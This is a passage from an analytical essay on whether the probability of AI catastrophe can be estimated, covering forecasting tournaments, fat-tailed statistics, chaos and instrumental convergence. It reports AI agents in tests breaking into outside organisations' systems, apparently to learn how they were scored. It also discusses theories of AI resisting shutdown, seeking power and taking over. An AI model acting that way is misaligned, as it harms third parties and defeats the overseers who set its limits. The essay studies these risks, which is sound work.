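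Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% and 30%. Evidence about timing continues to arrive. In the institute's earlier tournament in 2022, AI experts expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Both forecasts were too late, but the experts, who also gave the higher estimates of extinction risk, were closer. This supports the high-risk view only on the speed of progress. Most of the 2023 cruxes remain open until 2030.

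After eight weeks, the remaining disagreement looked like a difference in priors. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, one reader suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to use long arguments, because precedent is against them. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the failure of this one to persuade careful forecasters is strong evidence against it.

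### Field's survey

A simpler explanation for the disagreement is that many experts don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those who received it. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. The other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

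The experts who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. About 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, a basic idea in that research. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement.

The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Worried people may seek out the research, rather than become worried by reading it. Safety researchers made up about a tenth of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did the work.

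Field also had the experts read either a short warning about AI or another technology, or a short news article that didn't mention catastrophe. Their opinions barely changed in either case. A few minutes' reading is a poor test of whether knowledge changes minds, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their estimate barely changed either.

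### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. These incidents look like evidence that should distinguish between the tool view and the agent view.

The 2023 forecasts give only a rough idea of how surprised each side should have been. On the question about AI cyberattacks by 2030, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 10%. If the break-ins met the question's terms, they would favour the concerned group's view of AI by two to one. But neither group expected the answer to change its estimate of catastrophe much. The median concerned participant's estimate would be 21% whether or not the attacks happened, and the median sceptic's would be 0.12% if they did and 0.10%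 if they didn't. The question about dangerous abilities would have mattered more, but a break-in doesn't by itself show that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

Both sides can explain the break-ins. METR, the evaluation group that the 2023 question called by its old name, ARC Evals, concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. People who hold the agent view can say that systems attacked another company in pursuit of a harmless goal, as expected under the theory of instrumental convergence, while people who hold the tool view can say that engineers failed to seal off a test and can learn to do better. Neither explanation should count for much unless someone gave it, with a probability, before July.

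*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that rival camps agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources, and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. The second agreement is hard to reach. In 2023, almost every participant said that evidence of AI copying itself and evading shutdown would be alarming, but a few of the concerned group said it would reassure them, because it would mean the evaluators were good enough to catch it.

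## Estimating extreme losses from few data

People who agree on a model of a danger still have to put numbers into it, and for disasters those numbers come from a short record. Most years pass without a great war or a pandemic, and a few years account for most of the deaths. A distribution in which rare and very large events make up much of the total has a fat tail. Critics of p(doom) sometimes cite fat tails to argue that nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. But most of the mathematics of fat tails is about average losses, and people can sometimes estimate a probability even when they can't estimate the average.

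### Power laws

The usual model of a fat tail is a power law. If X is the number of deaths in a disaster, and L is the smallest number that counts as one, then

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α for any x above L.

The exponent α determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. A disaster ten times as large is 10^α times as rare. If α is 2, it is 100 times as rare, so disasters on the larger scale add only a tenth as much to the average. If α is 1/2, it is only about three times as rare, so the larger disasters add about three times as much. Each further tenfold increase in size multiplies the contribution by about three again, so the average has no limit. In general, the average is Lα/(α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

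When α is only slightly above 1, the average is finite but most disasters fall far below it. If α is 9/8, the average is nine times L, and the chance that a disaster exceeds it is (1/9)^(9/8), or about 8%, so about 92% of disasters are smaller than average. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb's textbook on the subject, gives the same 92% for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own about four-fifths of the land.

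When rare disasters cause most of the deaths, the average of a small sample usually falls below the true average. Suppose that ordinary accidents with some technology kill 100 people a year, and that each year also brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills a million. The true average is about 1,100 deaths a year. But about nine centuries in ten contain no such disaster, and the average over any of those centuries is 100. In the remaining centuries the average is at least 10,000. The errors cancel out over a very long time, but a person with one century of data will probably underestimate the danger by a factor of eleven.

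More data improves these estimates very slowly. In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations from a power law give as reliable an average as 30 observations from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It takes 543 if the exponent α is 3, and more than a billion for the 80/20 pattern. There will never be that many wars or pandemics to average. Taleb's textbook gives 100 billion for the 80/20 pattern. The two figures probably differ because the number needed grows without limit as α approaches 1, so a small change in α changes it enormously. With a normal distribution, halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many observations. With a power law whose α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), so halving it takes 512 times as many observations if α is 9/8.

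### Years without a catastrophe

A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no past catastrophes to average, but can still use the number of years without one to put an upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk is p every year, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were any higher, the chance of n years without a catastrophe would be less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound.

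After 75 years without a catastrophe, slightly more than the whole history of AI research, the 95% upper bound on the annual rate is 4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next 25 years would be 1 − 0.96²⁵, or about 64%. A rate of zero also fits the record, so the record can't distinguish a 25-year chance of 64% from one of 0.01%. Laplace's rule gives about 25%, but only because of its initial assumption about the rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe. If only the four years since the release of ChatGPT count, the exact bound is 53% a year. Even these bounds are unreliable for extinction, because people can only observe a history that they survived.

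The same problem affects the debate about whether war has declined. Steven Pinker and others have argued that the decades since the Second World War show a real fall in violence. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years and found that wars with more than five million deaths came 93 years apart on average. They also found that large wars seem to occur at random, without a trend. If so, a 60-year period would pass without a war of that size by chance about half the time.

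In *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, Cirillo writes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. This is slightly too strong. Sixty years without a major war are about twice as likely if such wars have stopped for good as if they continue at the old rate, so a gap that long should slightly raise our confidence that they have stopped.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known argument that fat tails make ordinary calculation break down is the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem," which comes from the economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asked how much consumption people should give up today to have one more unit of it for certain in the distant future.

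He assumed that an extra unit is worth more to people the less they have. If future consumption is C, with today's level set at 1, the extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η is a positive number that measures how averse people are to risk. Its worth therefore grows without limit as C approaches zero. He also assumed that nobody knows how widely future consumption might vary. In his main example, the logarithm of C follows a bell curve with an unknown spread s. People start with a prior for s proportional to s^(−k) and then learn from n past observations. The amount they should give up today is

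E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy,

where y is a possible value of the logarithm of C, f(y) is its probability density and β is a discount for the future.

If people knew s, then f would be an ordinary bell curve. As y falls, it would shrink faster than e^(−ηy) grows, so the integral would be finite. When they don't know s, they have to average over bell curves of many widths, and the wide ones supply most of the probability in the tail. For example, if the spread is 1, the chance of a fall of 6 or more is about one in a billion. If there is a 10% chance that the spread is really 3, the chance of that fall rises to about 0.2%, more than two million times as high. Averaging over every possible width gives a distribution whose tail is a power law with exponent n + k. No power law shrinks as fast as e^(−ηy) grows, so the integral is infinite. More observations increase n, but the integral is infinite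 for any finite n.

Weitzman put a floor under future consumption to get a finite answer, rather than conclude that people should give up everything they have. He based the floor on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) labels this floor D, for "death". The answer depends heavily on D, which must come from outside the model.

Weitzman guessed that the chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries was 5%, and that the chance of more than 20°C was 1%. He called these guesses "unbelievably crude", but argued that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the more weight the disaster should get, because vagueness fattens the tail of the distribution. Critics of p(doom) draw nearly the opposite lesson and think that estimates this crude should stay out of policy.

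The economist William Nordhaus argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed his objections in a draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One is that Weitzman's formula treats consumption near zero as infinitely bad, which implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact is one in 10^1,000,000. No society would do that, so Nordhaus prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

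He also pointed out that an upper limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinity, a result he credits to Christopher Costello and colleagues. Using records from an Antarctic ice core, he estimated that doubling carbon dioxide could cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already considered such a limit, and replied that nobody knows how much damage that much warming would do, so the possible loss would still be unbounded for practical purposes.

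Even with a fat tail, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption can be finite. If the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k (this k is unrelated to Weitzman's), the expected value is finite whenever η is below k + 1. Nordhaus looked at falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and judged that the tail was too thin to make it infinite. With k at 3, for example, η would have to be at least 4, which he thought was higher than people's choices normally imply. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, though, because a country in crisis can get help from other countries.

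Nordhaus's best point may be that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they might make the expected loss infinite without changing what people should do. He still thought the theorem was a useful warning, and he listed "robotic enslavement" among the other extreme events that deserve attention. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics.

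Weitzman's theorem can't show that it is impossible to give a catastrophe a probability. His calculation starts from a complete probability distribution, which already gives the chance that consumption falls below any given level. The result becomes infinite only when he multiplies those probabilities by how much people would value an extra unit of consumption.

### Extrapolating from smaller disasters

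Statisticians have a way to estimate the chance of events larger than any in the record. Taleb's textbook describes someone who designs a flood barrier for the worst flood so far. This person in effect gives anything worse a probability of zero, although the worst flood so far was itself worse than every flood before it. Extreme value theory avoids this mistake by using the moderately large events to estimate the shape of the tail. For a wide range of distributions, the events above a high threshold u approximately follow the formula

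P(X > u + w, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ is a scale parameter and ξ is 1/α, so a larger ξ means a fatter tail. Once a statistician has estimated both from the events above u, the formula gives the chance of events larger than any yet seen. Dutch engineers used this theory to decide how high to build their dykes.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the formula to the 331 conflicts in their war study that each killed more than 25,000 people. They estimated ξ at about 1.5, which makes α about two-thirds and the average infinite. But a war's deaths cannot exceed the world's population, then 7.2 billion, so they stretched the scale of deaths to put that limit at infinity. They then fitted the formula to the stretched numbers and converted the result back. After adjusting past deaths for population growth, they found that wars with more than 145,000 deaths had killed 17.7 million people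 on average, while the fitted tail implied an average of 36.9 million. The exact limit hardly matters, since a population of 9 billion would raise the tail's average only to 40.4 million.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) did the same for 72 epidemics since 429 BC. The average for the about 25 epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people was 13.9 million deaths, while the tail implied an average of 20.1 million. They estimated ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, so they could not be sure that ξ was above 1, the point at which the average becomes infinite if deaths have no upper limit.

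In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), the physicist Álvaro Corral doubted that the data showed a power law. He fitted a log-normal distribution to the same epidemics and found that it matched them about as well as a power law did. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the number of deaths follows a bell curve, and the average is always finite. Random samples of 72 values from the fitted distribution reproduced the patterns that Cirillo and Taleb had taken as signs of an infinite average. The estimate of α also kept rising as Corral restricted the data to larger epidemics, which is what a log-normal distribution would produce.

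### Averages and thresholds

These two models of epidemics differ on whether the average death toll would be infinite if population set no limit. But they give similar probabilities that an epidemic that kills more than 200,000 people will kill more than a billion. Cirillo and Taleb's estimates imply about 1.1%, and Corral's imply about 0.7%. Moving ξ down or up by one standard error, with σ unchanged, gives a range from 0.2% to 3%. This range is wide, but it would still help a government decide how much to spend on vaccines.

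The average loss is harder to estimate than the probability of crossing a threshold, because one enormous event can outweigh all the others in an average. For the probability, each epidemic counts as one if it crosses the threshold and zero if it doesn't, so none can outweigh the rest. Even if the average loss has no reliable estimate, it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe has none.

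Taleb would reply that the probability of crossing the threshold is the wrong thing to estimate. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019) argues that under fat tails there is no typical "collapse" or "disaster", so a yes-or-no forecast of one is a poor measure of the danger. He notes in his textbook that a trader whose forecasts are right 99.99% of the time can still go bankrupt on the one that is wrong. This is a good objection to forecasting only whether an event will do over $100 billion of damage, because the damage could be a thousand times that.

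It matters less when the threshold is already close to the worst possible outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's question, for example, covers only catastrophes that kill between about 800 million and 8 billion people. If the chance of that is 2%, the expected number of deaths is between 16 million and 160 million. Uncertainty about the size of the catastrophe therefore changes the estimate by at most a factor of ten, unless the estimate also includes future people who would never be born. For extinction, size adds no uncertainty about deaths, because everyone alive would die.

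### Recorded AI incidents

Extreme value theory works only if the mix of causes behind moderate events also produces the extreme ones and stays roughly the same. Individual events can have different causes, as Cirillo and Taleb say wars do. But they admit that the condition is doubtful for war. No conflict in their data killed more than 19% of the world's population, and a war among the Romans could not have reached Australia, whereas people now have weapons that could kill everyone.

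titotal shows how badly an extrapolation can go even with plenty of data. Researchers had recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that they followed a power law. Extending the line to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this seriously. The trend held while the number of deaths grew about a thousandfold, and extinction lies roughly another ten-millionfold beyond that. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. If two lines with those exponents start together at the edge of the data, their estimates for extinction differ by a factor of about 30 billion. This is a case in which the probability of crossing a threshold really is beyond estimation, but the reason is the distance from the data, which would be a problem with a thin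 tail too.

Deaths caused by AI would be an even worse starting point. titotal thinks there are too few to establish a trend, and that any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction. That result would describe present AI, while people are worried about future systems. Freitas-Groff's estimate of 0.07% has the same limitation, because it extrapolates from incidents with present AI systems.

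Many AI accidents are also a different kind of danger from an AI catastrophe. In his textbook, Taleb criticises people who compare Ebola with falls from ladders, because one fall doesn't cause another, while each case of Ebola can cause several more. A driverless car hitting a pedestrian is like a fall from a ladder. Even a complete record of such crashes would be almost no help in estimating the risk from an AI system that copied itself and resisted shutdown.

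Some AI incidents may be more like the catastrophes people fear. Criminals who use AI for small cyberattacks could use similar tools for large ones, so the sizes of those attacks might eventually support an extrapolation, at least until the tools change. The break-in at Hugging Face is more relevant to a loss of control than any car crash, because the agents attacked a target that nobody had authorised them to attack. But there have been few incidents like it, and none can be measured in deaths.

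An extrapolation from these incidents could be too high or too low, and it isn't clear which. Engineers study each failure and try to prevent the next, which would make the estimate too high. But a system capable enough to take control might also be able to avoid small, visible failures beforehand, and then the estimate would be too low.

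## Chaos, path dependence and the comparison of weather with climate

Some systems are hard to forecast even with the right model and plenty of data. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two histories that begin almost identically soon become very different. If AI development is chaotic, it may seem that nobody can forecast whether it will end in catastrophe.

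### A game of pinball

Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) uses a simplified game of pinball to show how quickly errors can grow. A ball moves without friction among three disks of radius R, which stand a distance L apart. Suppose the player's aim is off by a small distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball hits it where the surface is tilted slightly differently, by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this angle, so when the ball reaches the next disk, it is off by at least (2L/R)d. With disks 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

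An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the middle of the next disk may miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position more precisely without making its speed less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, could predict more than 12 bounces. A player who is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of the ball after three or four bounces, and a millionfold improvement in accuracy adds only about nine more.

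The Lyapunov time of a system is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, which is about 2.72. In this game it is roughly 0.6 of a bounce. If an error starts at size d₀ and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size D, the forecast lasts for about

T × ln(D/d₀),

where T is the Lyapunov time. So it isn't enough to know that a system is chaotic. The Solar System is chaotic too, but its Lyapunov time is about 5 million years, and astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

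### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather seems to be predictable only about two weeks ahead. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how this limit arises. A tiny error in a stormy region can completely change the pattern of clouds there within 6 to 12 hours. The difference then spreads into larger weather systems, and after about two weeks it has altered even the largest patterns on the planet.

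Better measurements may never remove this limit. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, imagines a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and predicts storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller eddies, but if errors in those eddies grow twice as fast, the forecast gains only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on. Even infinitely small boxes would give only 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days. Palmer adds that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion imply such a limit, and that the limit is an average, since some states of the atmosphere are easier to predict than others.

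Some researchers dispute the limit. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used an AI weather model called GraphCast to search for the starting conditions that would have given the best forecasts for 2020. The forecasts kept some accuracy for up to 33 days, but Vonich and Hakim could find those starting conditions only because they already knew what the weather had done. Selz and Craig tested GraphCast and five other AI weather models, and none reproduced the growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. Accurate long forecasts from such models are therefore weak evidence that the real atmosphere is predictable that far ahead.

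Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, think these models forecast well partly because of this flaw. The models learn from records that leave out the smallest and fastest movements of the air. They pick up the usual effect of those movements on large weather systems, without the errors that grow from them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of one model. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps was useful for 9.3 days, and the version with one-hour steps for only 2.0 days. Ignoring detail can therefore sometimes improve a forecast, but these models learned what to ignore from about 40 years of global weather data, and nobody has a comparable record of how technologies like advanced AI turn out.

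### From chaos to the future of AI

Small events can plausibly steer the development of AI. A researcher might happen on a new training method a year before anyone else, or a market panic might bankrupt the most careful company. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the US presidential election, and a margin that small could one day decide whether the government requires safety tests for AI. Nobody can foresee such events years ahead. If the outcome of AI development depends on them, the argument goes, nobody can forecast it either.

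It is hard to show that AI development is chaotic in the technical sense. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that markets probably involve some chaos, but that chaos is difficult to prove outside well-understood systems such as fluids. Nobody has measured a Lyapunov time for AI policy. But the argument requires only that small, unforeseeable events can have large effects.

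The conclusion is the weaker part of the argument, because weather forecasters deal with chaos by giving probabilities. According to Palmer, they typically run about 50 forecasts from almost identical starting conditions. If it rains in 35 of them, they can report a 70% chance of rain, and if the forecasts soon diverge, they know that the weather is unusually hard to predict. Relief agencies now use such probabilities to decide when to send supplies ahead of a disaster. Chaos prevents forecasters from saying whether it will rain on a given day next month, but they can still say how often it rains in that month.

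This doesn't show that anyone can do the same for AI. Weather forecasters know the equations that govern the air and can check their probabilities against the weather every day, while AI forecasters have neither advantage. But these difficulties come from untested models and missing data, and would remain even if AI development were not chaotic.

### What a superintelligence could predict

Chaos also comes up in arguments about the abilities of AI itself. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits what even an unboundedly intelligent system could predict, and so what it could plan. AI Impacts gives the example of a story in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends with factories able to kill everyone. No system could plan this, because some link in the chain would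 depend on something chaotic. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, similarly argues that wars, elections and cultures are too complex for anyone to predict or control completely.

The usual reply is that controlling something can be much easier than predicting it. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players score well by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* saw this as an example of how intelligence in general steers events towards the outcomes it favours. AI Impacts also accepts that someone can control a chaotic system if they can correct it faster than its Lyapunov time. An AI system in conflict with people would not need perfect foresight, since its opponents would face the same chaos with less intelligence.

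Anyone convinced by the argument that superintelligence has limits should think some routes to catastrophe less likely, and so should lower their p(doom). The argument therefore can't also be a reason to think that no probability can be given.

### Why climate is easier to forecast than weather

Critics of climate science have argued from chaos much as critics of p(doom) might. Skeptical Science's *Chaos theory and global warming* quotes Christopher Monckton's claim that chaos makes accurate long-term prediction of the climate impossible "by any method". The site replies that the Earth's energy imbalance drives the climate and is more predictable than the weather.

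A simple calculation shows why. Averaged over its surface, the Earth absorbs S(1 − a)/4 watts of sunlight per square metre. S is the strength of sunlight at the Earth's distance from the Sun, about 1,361 watts per square metre, and a is the share that the Earth reflects, about 0.3. The 4 is there because the Earth catches sunlight over the area of a disc but has the surface of a sphere, which is four times as large. A planet at temperature T, measured from absolute zero, radiates about σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a known constant. The temperature is steady when the two are equal:

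S(1 − a)/4 = σT⁴.

This gives a temperature of about −18°C. The surface is about 33°C warmer because greenhouse gases make it harder for heat to escape.

The calculation leaves out storms because a storm moves heat from one place to another but barely changes the total. If the planet becomes too warm for the sunlight it absorbs, it radiates more heat and cools down. This balance tends to shrink errors, which in pinball grow with every bounce. The balance can shift, but mostly because of slow changes that scientists can measure, such as changes in the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate change, compares this to the seasons. Nobody can forecast Norway's weather on a particular day next January, but we know that January there will be colder than July, because Norway receives much less sunlight in winter.

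Forecasts of the climate in 2100 still depend on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then, and energy balance can't determine that. Climate scientists therefore usually give separate projections for different emissions paths. A forecaster of AI could likewise give one probability of catastrophe if governments restrict the most capable systems and another if they don't.

### The chess engine

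Chess is the usual example of a predictable result with unpredictable steps. An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. But the amateur can be almost certain of losing. People who expect catastrophe think humanity would likewise lose a conflict with superintelligent AI, in some way that nobody can foresee.

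This comparison came up in the comments on MIRI (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for persuading governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI. A critic complained that the institute, where Yudkowsky works, is confident of doom but makes no checkable predictions about what will happen first. Yudkowsky's answer that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps towards them did not convince the critic. Someone replied that people can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead.

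The critic answered that this compares two different kinds of quantity, an average and a single day's weather. The climate is harder to predict for 2100 than for 2040, just as the weather is harder to predict ten days ahead than three. Another commenter added that people who forecast the climate of 2100 also forecast it for 2040 and 2070, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand. So even if the endpoint of AI development is predictable, anyone who predicts it should normally be able to predict some earlier events too.

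An eventual outcome can sometimes be predicted even when its timing cannot. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say whether it will decay in the next minute, but the chance that it survives an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Its eventual decay is predictable because decay is irreversible and the chance of it is the same every minute. Extinction is also irreversible, but the risk of it need not stay the same. A steady 1% risk each year would add up to about 52% by 2100. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. A forecaster who expects eventual extinction therefore has to explain why the risk would persist.

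The critic accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict, as when a chemical reaction settles into equilibrium, but saw no convincing reason to expect an equilibrium after AGI, or to think that everyone would be dead if there were one. The critic also objected that "winning" has no clear meaning outside a game. Chess has two players, and one loses whatever the other gains. AI systems and people might not form two sides, the systems might not want to win, and winning might mean owning more than people do rather than killing them.

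*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* adds that chess players start with equal forces and see the whole board, whereas an AI system trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments have. People could also ask other AI systems for help, as a chess player could copy the moves of a second engine.

People are sure that Stockfish will win because chess programs have beaten the best human players in a huge number of games since the late 1990s. That record is a reference class, and there is none for conflicts between humanity and superintelligent AI. The comparison shows that an outcome can be predictable when the steps towards it are not, but it can't show that AI catastrophe is such an outcome.

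### Pólya's urn

Small events can also matter without chaos. A process is path-dependent if early events have lasting effects on how it turns out. For example, if most companies adopt one way of building AI, chip makers may design hardware for it and students may learn it, so a safer method may never catch up.

The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple case in the 1920s. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps doing this. Each red ball drawn makes red more likely next time. The share of red balls eventually settles near some value, but a new urn would probably settle near a different one. The early draws matter most. The first changes the share of red from a half to either two-thirds or one-third, while the thousandth changes it by less than 0.1 percentage points.

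Nobody can predict where the share will settle, but its probability distribution is known exactly. After two draws, the chance of two reds is ½ × ⅔, or one-third. The chance of two blues is the same, which leaves one-third for one of each. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n, so every number of reds is equally likely. The long-run share is therefore equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

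Suppose a long-run share of red above 90% counts as a catastrophe. Before the first draw, the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10%. It rises to 19% if the first ball is red and falls to 1% if it is blue. A single chance event can thus make the risk 19 times as high. But 10% was still the correct probability beforehand, so path dependence alone does not prevent an outcome from having a probability.

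The 10% does depend on knowing the rule for adding balls, since other rules give different probabilities. Laplace assumed that every value of his unknown chance was equally likely, but here the even spread follows from the rule.

| Rule, starting with one red and one blue | Where the share of red settles | Chance that it settles above 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Add a ball of the opposite colour | 50% | 0% |
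| Add one ball of the same colour | Anywhere, with equal probability | 10% |
| Add two balls of the same colour | Anywhere, but more often near 0% or 100% | About 20% |
| Add one ball of the same colour, with the odds of drawing each colour proportional to the square of its number | 0% or 100% | 50% |

Someone who didn't know which of these rules applied could say only that the chance was between 0% and 50%, unless they gave each rule a probability and took a weighted average. The result would depend on those probabilities, much as Anna's and Ben's estimates depended on their priors.

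A system is even harder to predict when the rule governing it changes. Heninger and Johnson write that people can reliably predict the statistics of simple chaotic systems, but not of systems whose statistics change unpredictably. AI development may be closer to the second kind, because governments can pass new laws, researchers can replace the training methods, and AI systems increasingly help to design their successors. A forecaster could still assign probabilities to changes in the rule, but would have few past examples to work from.

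### What could play the part of energy balance

The first urn in the table behaves most like the climate. Whenever red gets ahead, the rule makes blue more likely to catch up, so the early draws stop mattering. For AI to behave this way, a similar constraint would have to push development back towards the same outcome after a surprise, whichever company was ahead and whoever had won the last election. People would also need to measure that constraint in advance, as they can with sunlight and carbon dioxide.

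A constraint that did for AI forecasts what energy balance does for climate forecasts would have to bear on whether AI causes a catastrophe. Competition between companies might make it predictable that AI will become more capable, but this wouldn't settle whether capable AI kills anyone. Instrumental convergence is more directly relevant, since it concerns what AI systems would try to do. The ability of governments and engineers to correct their mistakes might push the other way. If both operate, a forecaster needs to know which is stronger. Physicists can test energy balance on Mars and Venus as well as on Earth, but the proposed constraints on AI have to rest on reasoning and on the behaviour of much weaker AI systems.

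## Reasoning from structure instead of past cases

A structural argument estimates how likely an event is from features of the situation, such as people's incentives and abilities, without counting past cases. It can set bounds on the probability of an event even if nothing like it has happened before. Nobody has died on Mars, but someone who gives a 20% chance that people will land there by 2040 can't consistently give more than a 20% chance that someone will die there by then. If they also give a 5% chance that a crew will land with no way home and supplies that run out before 2040, they can't give less than a 5% chance of a death.

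If a catastrophe requires condition A, its probability is at most P(A), and if condition B would be enough to cause it, its probability is at least P(B). These limits follow from logic, but the values of P(A) and P(B) do not, and neither do the claims that A is necessary and that B is sufficient.

### Instrumental convergence

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro warned that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will win more games if it stays switched on and has more computing power. Unless its designers take precautions, it therefore has a reason to resist shutdown and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed means that would help with almost any goal, including staying in existence, keeping one's present goals,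 improving one's abilities and acquiring resources.

Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this into mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version, a system can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and pick one of three others. Its goal gives each outcome a different score. The same four scores can be assigned in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the top score in only six. In the other 18, or 75%, the best choice is to stay on. With 99 other outcomes instead of three, the share would be 99%. Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result, which is that in environments with certain symmetries, the choice that keeps more options open is best for most ways of shuffling the scores.

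The proof covers only systems that choose perfectly and know exactly how their environment works. It also counts goals, and that count gives a probability only if every goal is equally likely, but developers don't pick goals at random. If they can reliably train a system to accept shutdown, it will have a goal compatible with shutdown, however rare such goals are.

Turner has since cautioned against using the result to predict what training will produce. A trained system needn't choose perfectly, and Turner argued in 2022 that its goal needn't be the reward used to train it. That year, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to many imperfect decision-makers, so the assumption of perfect choice now matters less than which goals training produces.

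The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) by asking what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found that they would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires or give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, which include self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concluded that these findings give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic.

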